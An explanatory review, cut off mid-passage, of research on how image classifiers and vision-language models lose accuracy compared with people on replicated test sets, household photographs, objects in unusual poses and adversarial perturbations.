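Noise, stickers and fences visibly change a picture, but models can also lose accuracy on clear photographs just because someone else collected them. These losses are harder to explain than those under blur or noise because the photographs have no visible damage.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

For almost a decade, researchers had compared networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet test photographs, and often adjusted their networks to score higher on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this progress would carry over to new photographs. They made a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the procedure used for the original.

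Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and kept to uploads from about the same period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw grids of 48 photographs and picked out those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers saw each photograph. The share of workers who picked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how obviously the photograph fits its label. The grids also included original test photographs, so the researchers could measure their selection frequencies too. For each category, they chose ten new photographs with a similar spread of selection frequencies to the originals, then removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

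Networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the resulting 10,000 photographs. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, ResNet-152's from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for about 1 point of the drop.

The results are evidence against the obvious explanation for the drop in accuracy, which is overfitting to the old photographs through years of reuse. Later networks had had more opportunity to overfit, so their accuracy should have fallen more. It fell slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out a kind of overfitting that reduces every network's accuracy by the same amount.

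### Whether the new photographs are harder

Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photographs were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of photographs matters, they drew two more test sets from the same candidates:

| Photographs chosen for each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
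| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The photographs in all three sets are correctly labelled, but accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which photographs were chosen. That effect doesn't explain the loss on the matched set. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the new ones were, if anything, a little easier.

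Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would pick a photograph. The Flickr candidates included many poor examples, whereas the ImageNet photographs had already been filtered. If a candidate and an ImageNet photograph both get seven votes out of ten, the candidate's score is more likely to be too high. Matching the votes therefore produces a new set that is harder than the old one.

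In a simplified model of the process, the true selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers per photograph, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of frequencies among the candidates. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, ten workers per photograph produce a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered candidates' share falls to 9%.

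Engstrom and colleagues then showed each photograph from both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, reversing the new set's small apparent advantage. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point loss remained unexplained.

Labels are another part of the explanation. A photograph of a desk may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, all of them ImageNet categories, but the usual scoring method counts only one as correct. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) gives two or more valid labels to nearly half of the photographs in ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that such photographs are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set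 and cause a substantial part of the loss in accuracy. This explanation probably overlaps with the first, because workers may well be less willing to pick a cluttered photograph. The two effects therefore can't simply be added.

### Trained people on both sets

If the new photographs are harder, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They used all 1,000 categories, so participants had to tell apart 118 breeds of dog. Five of the researchers trained for the task by practising on 3,000 photographs, writing a guide to the categories and consulting a judge of dog competitions. They then labelled 1,000 photographs from each set, shuffled together, with no time limit. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per category, and took a median of 26 seconds per image.

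The study counts an answer as correct if it matches any valid label. To find the valid labels, three of the five had earlier reviewed every first-choice answer that 72 networks gave for about 40,000 photographs. These are the results, with three of the networks for comparison:

| Observer | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp (CNN) | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
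| FixRes (CNN, a billion extra images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

All the networks in the study lost 5 to 8 points on the new photographs, even with credit for any valid label, while each person lost less than 1. The people's scores were not too close to perfect for a loss to show, since Person A did worse than FixRes on the original photographs but better on the new ones. Three of the people had reviewed the photographs before and may have remembered some of them, although they then avoided them for six months. Persons D and E, who had never seen the photographs, lost about as much as A and B.

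These results are compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' correction. The new photographs are somewhat harder for crowd workers scanning a grid, and that extra difficulty affects networks but hardly affects trained people who take their time. Even on the photographs that people typically labelled within a minute, FixRes's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while no person's fell by more than about a point. Matching the difficulty more carefully would shrink the networks' loss, but people kept their accuracy without closer matching.

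Shankar and colleagues also provide a better measure of human accuracy on ImageNet than the well-known earlier one, which came from a single person who labelled 1,500 photographs. People began claiming in 2015 that machines had surpassed humans on ImageNet, but the best networks were then still 3 to 9 points below the five people in this study. By 2020, the best network, FixRes, was about level with them on the original photographs, partly because of its results on animals. On the 590 categories of objects, people scored 97.0 to 99.1% on the original set and FixRes scored 95.0%. On the new set, people scored 96.7 to 99.8% and FixRes scored 89.1%. The ten photographs that all five people got wrong showed nine dogs and a monkey, while 19 of the 27 photographs that all 72 networks got wrong showed objects.

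### Household objects in odd places

ImageNetV2 is modelled on ImageNet, so it also reflects the habits of people who share photographs online. They tend to photograph a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs are usually found. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) wanted a test without these regularities, so they paid people to take new photographs at home for *ObjectNet*.

A worker chose an object they owned from a short list of names, without seeing an example. An app then assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera positions and one of 50 rotations. The phone's screen showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object until it lined up with the box. The researchers threw out about half of the 95,824 photographs, many because workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The remaining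 50,000 cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

On those 113 categories, six networks, ranging from AlexNet to the best network of 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. ResNet-152 named 29% of the new photographs correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people were about 95% accurate.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the unusual rooms, rotations and camera positions. They report that accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera positions. But they ranked the conditions separately for each category before averaging, which produces a gap even when the conditions have no effect. Each category has roughly 40 photographs per room. If a network's true accuracy were 30% in all four rooms, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst.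 Backgrounds may still affect accuracy, but the 15-point difference is poor evidence that they do. Controlled experiments that turn a single object are a better test of rotation.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected instead that Barbu and colleagues had given the networks whole scenes. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas many in ObjectNet show an object among others. Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and tested networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. The gain was 20 to 30 points when he tested both whole scenes and boxes with his own code, which did worse than the original code on whole scenes. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

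Whether cropping makes the test fairer depends on what the test is for. The dataset was meant to test whether networks can recognise objects from unusual angles, and failing to find the banana in a scene is a different kind of error. But a person looking at the scene has to find the banana too, so a network that needs someone else to find it is less capable. Borji also found wrong labels, easily confused categories (padlock and combination lock, for instance) and objects that he thought people would struggle to name. The 95% for people came from asking them which objects were present in a scene, which is a different task from choosing one label. Even on generous assumptions, Borji estimated that networks would still score at least 15 points lower on this dataset than on ImageNet.

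### Effective robustness

A network that loses fewer points on a new test set isn't necessarily more robust, because better networks tend to lose less anyway. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line predicts the new accuracy closely from the old one:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the new set exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy on the original set. For example, the line predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the original set will score 63% on the new one. If the model scores 70%, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. The best network in the 2019 study scored 72.2% on the new set, only 0.4 points above the prediction.

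People score higher on the new set than the networks' results would predict. In Shankar and colleagues' results, a line through ResNet-50 and AdvProp predicts about 86% for Person A on the new set, 5 points below the actual score. A line based on two networks is rough, but FixRes falls slightly below it despite training on a billion extra images, so a larger training set was evidently not enough to match the human advantage.

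Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, cite Recht's group, the ObjectNet team and a 2020 study by Rohan Taori and colleagues for the earlier pattern, in which accuracy on each new test set rose in a straight line with accuracy on ImageNet. Only enormous amounts of training data lifted a model above the line, and then only slightly. CLIP was the first well-known model to rise far above it. Mayo and colleagues say that CLIP and a related model called LiT broke the pattern, and they credit this to learning from images and text together.

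However, CLIP also learned from different images, which may matter more than the text. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on images that included no drawings, the captions did little to help the models recognise drawings. Training two models on the same web photographs, one with captions and one with category labels, would show whether the text or the images explain CLIP's results on natural photographs.

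Effective robustness is also a slightly unfair measure when models have different training sets. For an ImageNet network, the original test photographs come from the same source as its training data, while the new ones are less familiar. For CLIP, neither test set comes from its training source. Part of CLIP's advantage may therefore be that its ImageNet score was not raised by a familiar source, so it did not lose that benefit on the new test.

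### How long people need to look

The dispute over ImageNetV2 was hard to settle partly because nobody had a good measure of how difficult a photograph is to recognise. Mayo and colleagues proposed minimum viewing time, which is how long people must see an image before most of them can name the object.

The researchers took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering 50 categories found in both, and cropped them around the object. Each photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. The viewer then chose one of 50 names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. After removing faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers about 4,771 photographs from 2,647 online workers. If most people name a photograph incorrectly at 50 milliseconds but correctly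 at 100 and above, its minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. With only seven people per duration, one answer can change the result, so the measure is more reliable for groups of photographs than for single ones.

Twelve people repeated part of the test in a laboratory. With 10 seconds to look, they were right nearly every time, about 10 percentage points more often than the online workers. At 17 milliseconds they did half as well as the online workers, probably because the online workers' slow home monitors showed the image for longer than intended.

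Both test sets consist mostly of easy photographs, which account for nearly 90% of a model's measured performance. ObjectNet was about as easy for people as ImageNet, although its makers meant it to challenge machines. Mayo and colleagues suggest that easy photographs dominate partly because datasets usually include a photograph only if several workers quickly agree about it. A test full of easy photographs is reasonable if most photographs in the world are easy, but its average score is a poor guide to performance on the hard ones, which may matter most in a hospital or a car.

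Most models did much worse on photographs that people need longer to recognise, and the gap between their ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was wider on these photographs. Larger versions of most models improved mainly on the easy photographs. Larger versions of CLIP improved on both easy and hard ones, though the largest seemed to lose some of this advantage. People's accuracy hardly fell with difficulty when they had 10 seconds. This is partly because the photographs were sorted by people's accuracy and not the models'. A photograph counts as having a 10-second viewing time only if most people recognised it in 10 seconds.

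The remaining gap between people and models may have been small even in 2023. In MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023), Simon Kornblith, who worked with Hermann on texture bias but not on this study, said that the slow photographs are generally much harder for computer vision, but that the best systems were "only a bit worse than humans".

It is still unclear why some photographs take longer to recognise than others. Mayo and colleagues compared viewing times with human notes on pose, lighting and other properties of the ImageNet photographs and found no correlation. Easy photographs look typical of their category, while hard ones are unusual in many different ways. Networks show some of the same difficulty. A ResNet-50 learned the slow photographs later in training and reached its final prediction for them in later layers. These two measures, combined with the size of the smallest deliberate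 change that fooled the network, predicted whether a photograph needed a short, medium or long viewing time with only 47.7% accuracy.

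## Objects seen from unusual viewpoints

Experiments that rotate a single object against a plain background isolate the effect of viewpoint, which ObjectNet does not. Unusual viewpoints mostly slow people down in these experiments, but they cause many networks to misname the object.

### Typical views and tilted drawings

People recognise an object most easily from certain viewpoints, which psychologists call canonical. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes two explanations. One is that these views show features that people associate with the object, such as an elephant's trunk or a piano's keyboard. The other is that people have seen the object more often from these viewpoints. The explanations are hard to separate for everyday objects, because people usually see a piano from a side that shows the keyboard. But familiarity can't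 be the whole explanation, because some views remain easier even when experimenters control for it.

In 1985, Pierre Jolicoeur showed that people take longer to name drawings of everyday objects when the drawings are tilted, and that the extra time grows roughly in proportion to the tilt. This happens even though tilting hides nothing, since an upside-down drawing of a chair still contains all the chair's lines. Turning the chair itself to face away (a rotation in depth) adds another difficulty, because it hides some parts and reveals others.

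### Parts or stored views

In the 1990s, psychologists used evidence of how viewpoint impairs recognition to argue about how people store the shapes of objects. In Biederman's theory, people store an arrangement of simple volumes, called geons, which look much the same from most angles, so viewpoint should matter little. In 1993, Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein set out three conditions for this. The object must divide into distinct parts, its arrangement of parts must differ from those of the other objects in the test, and both views must show the same arrangement. They found that when these conditions held, rotation in depth impaired recognition little, both for familiar objects and for invented ones built from distinctive volumes.

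Michael Tarr, Heinrich Bülthoff and others argued that people instead store several views of each object and match what they see to the nearest one. Their evidence came largely from unfamiliar objects that resemble one another, such as figures made of stacked cubes or wires bent like paper clips. People who had learned such objects from a few viewpoints recognised them less well the further a new view was from the learned ones.

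The choice of objects explains much of the disagreement. Two bent paper clips have the same kind of parts, so they can't be told apart by a list of parts, and Biederman and Gerhardstein objected that such objects don't meet their conditions. Critics replied that everyday recognition often doesn't meet them either, for example when someone tells two similar cars apart. Tarr and colleagues also reported in 1998 that viewpoint affected the recognition of single geon-like volumes, which is harder to reconcile with Biederman's theory. People may well use part descriptions when the parts differ and stored views when they don't. Jolicoeur's tilted drawings don't show which account is right, because turning a picture upside down also changes which part is above which. If part descriptions include such relations, they too would lead us to expect worse recognition.

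Some researchers still think people recognise objects using a description that doesn't depend on viewpoint. Fu and colleagues, who tested people and networks on point clouds, hold that people build a three-dimensional description of an object and don't merely memorise flat views.

### Strange poses for classifiers

The web photographs used to train vision networks show most objects from a narrow range of angles. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues exploited this with a renderer, a program that draws a 3-D model from any direction. They searched for poses in which Google's Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, would misclassify objects that it recognised in their usual poses. The network misclassified 97% of the possible poses, labelling a school bus as a garbage truck or a punching bag, for example. The poses also varied in position and distance from the camera, so rotation alone did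 not cause all the errors.

That figure is now out of date. In a 2023 study of 37 networks by Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny, the most robust was Noisy Student, which misclassified 14.5% of random poses. It had also been the most accurate model on distorted images in 2021. The two percentages come from different objects and ranges of pose, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of progress. Abbas and Deny also found that training on tilted photographs helped networks recognise tilted objects but not objects rotated in depth. Networks did worst when an object was 90 degrees from its usual pose, whichever axis it turned around.

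### People and models on the same poses

Neither study included people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) tested both people and models on 51 objects from ImageNet categories. The researchers left out objects that look the same from every side, such as balls, and objects with no clear upright pose, such as pens. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random orientations, without a background, so only the pose differed between pictures of the same object.

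From these they chose 51 upright pictures, 51 turned ones that Noisy Student classified correctly and 45 turned ones that it got wrong. (It recognised the other six objects in all 180 orientations.) The observer had to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. The wrong name was the one that Noisy Student had given or, where it had been right, usually its second guess.

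Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and twelve others saw it for 150 milliseconds. A flickering noise pattern followed for half a second, and then the two names appeared. Each person saw each object in only one pose, because seeing an object once makes it much easier to recognise from another angle. Everyone then repeated the test with the same pictures and no time limit, taking about two seconds per picture.

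The models were five image classifiers, both CNNs and transformers, and seven vision-language models. These are the accuracies:

| Observer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
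| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The classifiers scored 91 to 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain their poor results at unusual viewpoints. Even the best classifier, SWAG, scored only 70.1% there, despite having trained on 3.6 billion images.

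The choice of pictures did put networks at a disadvantage, since nearly half the turned ones were included because Noisy Student had misidentified them. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those, little better than guessing. They averaged 80.0% on the turned pictures that Noisy Student had got right, while people with unlimited time were nearly perfect, so a gap of almost 20 points remains on the fairer half. Even there, the wrong name was one that a network had rated as plausible, which could mislead other networks more than people. Having only two names to choose from also helped people. Someone who can't make out a stretcher from an odd angle may still recognise it when the only alternative is "matchstick". People would probably score below 98.9% if they had to name the objects unaided.

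### Why Gemini did so well

Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons for Gemini's robustness. A vision-language model receives both names along with the picture, so it might check each name against the image, as a person can. The five classifiers can't do this because they score all 1,000 ImageNet labels before two of those scores are compared. But GPT-4o and Claude also received the names and did worse, so access to the names isn't enough to make a model robust.

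Gemini may also have been trained on more images, or on more images of objects from odd angles, but Google published too little about its training data for outsiders to check. The researchers also suggest that Gemini may have been trained on pictures of these same objects, because the 3-D models were available online. However, the test used random new orientations, so a few ordinary pictures of each object would probably not have been enough. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, did at least as well as Pro.

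The exact scores should be treated with some caution. The researchers left out a few pictures for which Gemini's safety filter blocked an answer. On the turned pictures that had fooled Noisy Student, rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91%. Neither point casts doubt on Gemini's lead over the other models. The scoring may have lowered some of the other models' results, because an answer that matched neither name counted as wrong. This could explain why Claude 3 Opus scored below chance.

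### Brief looks and different mistakes

After seeing turned objects for 40 milliseconds, people identified 69.8% of them correctly, about the same as the classifiers' 67.1%. The similarity is partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers chose exposure times that would put people between chance and perfect accuracy, and chose many of the pictures because a network had failed on them. People's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the turned pictures that Noisy Student got right and those it got wrong, so at 40 milliseconds they may well have done worse than the classifiers on the pictures it got right.

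The errors differed even where the totals matched. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, but not on those that people got wrong. Guessing complicates this result. If people recognise a share $k$ of the pictures and guess on the rest, their accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so an accuracy of 69.8% means that they recognised only about 40% of the turned objects. On the other 60%, chance decided whether they were right, and such errors can't be consistent with anyone's. People's errors were indeed more varied than the networks'. A better sign of a real difference is that the pictures that fooled Noisy Student lowered the other classifiers' accuracy by 26 points but had no significant effect on people's. Averaging over many answers removes most of the noise from guessing, so a weakness that people shared with networks should have been visible there.

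Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on an object's overall structure, even when they see it for only 40 milliseconds, while networks rely on details. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, whereas three of the four people who saw it briefly got it right. People, but not the classifiers, confused jellyfish with lampshades, which have a similar outline. These examples fit the idea, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results.

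### What people do with the extra time

Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need additional mental processes, which take time, to recognise objects in unusual poses. The best evidence is the comparison between viewing times of 40 and 150 milliseconds, because the procedure was otherwise the same. With the longer time, accuracy rose by almost 19 points on turned objects and by 8 on upright ones. The further gain with unlimited time is harder to interpret, because that test had no mask, the names were on the screen from the start, and people were seeing the pictures for the second time.

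The same process that recognises an upright chair may take longer to recognise one from an odd view because that view provides less evidence per millisecond. The researchers list this possibility along with recurrent processing within the visual system and exchanges between vision and other parts of the brain, including those that control eye movements. These exchanges probably begin too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

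Mental rotation is a more specific proposal, in which people turn an image of the object in their mind until it matches a familiar view. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler made the idea famous in 1971, when they asked people whether two drawings of block figures showed the same figure or mirror images. Response time increased linearly with the angle between the figures, by about one second for every 60 degrees. At that speed, 110 extra milliseconds would allow a turn of less than 7 degrees. People rotate simple, familiar shapes such as letters faster, but rotation still seems unlikely to explain most of the early gain. It could contribute during the two seconds that people took without a time limit.

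To tell mental rotation from other processing, an experiment would have to vary the angle in small steps and measure how long people need to see the object at each. If they rotate the object mentally, that time should grow steadily with the angle, even when the picture is only tilted and no part of the object is hidden. If they instead lack visual evidence, the time should depend more on what the view hides, so a violin pointing at the viewer would be harder to recognise than one upside down, although it has turned only half as far. The experiment could also look for intermediate stages, since someone mentally turning a shape from 120 degrees to upright should, at some moment, be especially quick to recognise it at 60 degrees. Lynn Cooper found this pattern in 1976, but with abstract shapes that people compared with their mirror images.

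People may have to mentally rotate a shape to tell it from its mirror image, because the two have the same parts, but they can identify an elephant by its trunk at any angle. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) gave people and vision-language models a mirror-image test with letter-like shapes at 36 angles. Even if people's response times on this test increased in a perfectly straight line with the angle, that wouldn't show that people rotate objects in order to name them.

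Ollikka and colleagues didn't vary the viewing angle systematically, which they name as their study's main limitation. Many of the pictures that people found hardest showed a long object end-on or hid a telltale part, such as a watch's face, so people may have failed because they could see too little of the object. But people also failed to recognise a jellyfish and a parachute that were only tilted, and hidden parts can't explain those failures.

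### Shading from behind

Ollikka and colleagues point out that separating texture from structure would require changing the texture of 3-D objects independently of their shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* did this for 100 models from ten categories, such as elephant, mug and helmet. The researchers rendered each model from 12 directions and covered it with textures from other objects. They made two versions of each picture, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on one another, and one showing only a flat, textured silhouette. They classed views from the front or side as typical and views from behind as atypical.

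Students with unlimited viewing time correctly named the shape in 95% of typical views, with or without shading. For atypical views, they were right 94% of the time with shading but 85% without it. The five networks, by contrast, benefited more from shading on typical views, where it raised their average accuracy by 12 points, than on atypical ones, where it added 8. Shading also raised their shape bias from 56% to 70%, so experiments with flat silhouettes may exaggerate how strongly networks rely on texture.

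The researchers conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, and need to do this most when the outline is uninformative. They argue that networks treat shading as just another surface pattern, learned mainly from typical views.

Their own follow-up weakens this argument. They retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer, using shaded pictures of typical views. The network then lost 7.7 points on atypical views when the pictures were flat and 5.4 when they were shaded, while people lost 9.6 and 1.2. Shading reduced the loss for both, but less for the network. Reweighting the features of an existing network is unlikely to have given it a three-dimensional model of an elephant, so at least some of the human pattern can arise without one.

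When the researchers retrained the whole transformer on typical views, it classified 97.2% of flat pictures of atypical views correctly, well above the human score. However, the training pictures came from the same 100 object models, so the network had already been trained on the same elephants and mugs seen from the front. Recognising new objects from behind would be a harder test. An object's outline from behind is also nearly the mirror image of its outline from the front, at least when the camera is level with it.

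Training on several views of each scene may work better than training on separate photographs. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. These networks learned from sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement, which people also have when they walk round a chair. The experiments tested shape perception, so they don't show that such networks can name objects in unusual poses.

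Networks trained on ordinary images still lose accuracy as the viewpoint changes, including on tasks other than naming objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well they mark out objects in a scene after seeing examples from a few angles. Most did worse the further the new view was from the examples. SigLIP2, one of the best models on the visual anagrams, got much worse at extreme angles, while DINOv2 declined less. A network that is sensitive to how parts are arranged can evidently still do badly when the viewpoint changes that arrangement.

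### Multimodal models since Gemini 1.5

A search in October 2026 found no study testing whether that year's multimodal models can name objects in unusual poses, though one may exist. Recent studies mostly test how well models judge the rotation itself. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests how well GPT-5.4 and other models judge an object's rotation, using photographs of products on a turntable taken 5 degrees apart. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) includes questions about whether an object, such as a building or a mug, is in its usual pose.

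In *RotBench* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually noticed that a photograph was upside down, but all the models tested had trouble telling a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. These errors are weak evidence about whether the models can name rotated objects, because a person can recognise a tilted chair without being able to give the angle, and a model might do the same.

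*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) includes a picture of a human figure made only of points of light. Newer Gemini models could recognise the figure as a body when it was upright, but tilting the picture by 20 degrees disrupted the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a single example, and the picture has far less visual detail than a photograph of a chair.

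*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the largest recent test of this kind, tested nine smaller models with public weights on multiple-choice questions about pictures, first with the original pictures and then with altered ones. Flipping the pictures vertically lowered accuracy more than 39 of 42 kinds of severe distortion did. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are strongly biased towards things being the usual way up. But a vertical flip also makes printed words hard to read and swaps above with below, so a model could recognise every object and still get the question wrong.

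## Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint to notice, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. A network that copes well with noise and blur can still get almost every image wrong after such a change. Under some conditions, the same kind of change also affects people, so this may not be a basic difference between models and human vision.

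### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested an assumption that most researchers took for granted. A tiny change to a photograph of a bus doesn't turn the bus into anything else, so a good network should still call it a bus. They picked a wrong label and had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. The search works much like training, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights, to make the wrong label more probable.

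"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a method for finding small changes to an image that make a network mislabel it. The method worked for every image tested, with AlexNet, a network trained on YouTube frames, and small networks that read handwritten digits. AlexNet labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

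The direction of a change affected accuracy far more than its size did. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Perturbations computed for one network also fooled others. A network with 100 units in each hidden layer misclassified 20.3% of digits altered to fool a network with 200 units per layer, although larger random noise caused no errors in it. The larger network misclassified only 6.6% of digits altered to fool the smaller one. Some perturbations even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, so not all of them were specific to a single network.

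### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which might leave odd pockets where the answer is wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument is easiest to follow with a classifier that has no hidden layers and simply computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

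$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose it takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "dog". Now change every input by 0.004, about one brightness level. If the change is upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every input raises the score by 0.00004, and the total is

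$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 \approx 6.0$$

If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The score then shifts by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

Both changes alter each input by the same amount, but the aligned one has nearly 400 times the effect. If the usual logistic function converts the score to a probability, a shift from −3 to +3 raises the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%, while a random change would leave it at 5%. This is also why a network's tolerance for random noise is a poor guide to how well it will withstand a computed change.

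Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the digits easily. For deep networks, they calculated the perturbation in one step by treating the network as linear near the image. A network for reading all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such a crude method should work only if networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up.

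Many networks are built from a huge number of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by counting how often a network switches from one piece to another as an image changes. It found significantly more switches in the adversarial direction than in a random one, and concluded that this falsifies the linear account. The result does refute the strict version, in which the original and altered images lie on the same linear piece. But small changes can add up without exact linearity, as long as the wrong label's score keeps rising as the image changes.

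In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin raised a different objection, that the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. Doubling the inputs in the example doubles the shift of 6.0, but it may also double the usual difference in score between a dog and a cat, in which case the attack would be no more effective. A tiny change can fool a classifier only if the classifier relies on patterns that are also tiny at each pixel. The linear account doesn't explain why a network would learn to rely on such patterns.

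### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on these patterns because they work. A feature, in their terms, is any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. Take a task with two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

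$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Features that help predict the correct label, but stop doing so when an attacker slightly alters the image, are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour a dog's ears over a faint pattern that is common in photographs of dogs. An attacker can then reverse the faint pattern without visibly changing the ears.

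Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, and went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Alter each training photograph slightly so that this network gives it a chosen wrong label. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the network calls it a cat.
3. Replace the correct label with the wrong one, so that the dog is now filed under "cat".
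4. Train a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

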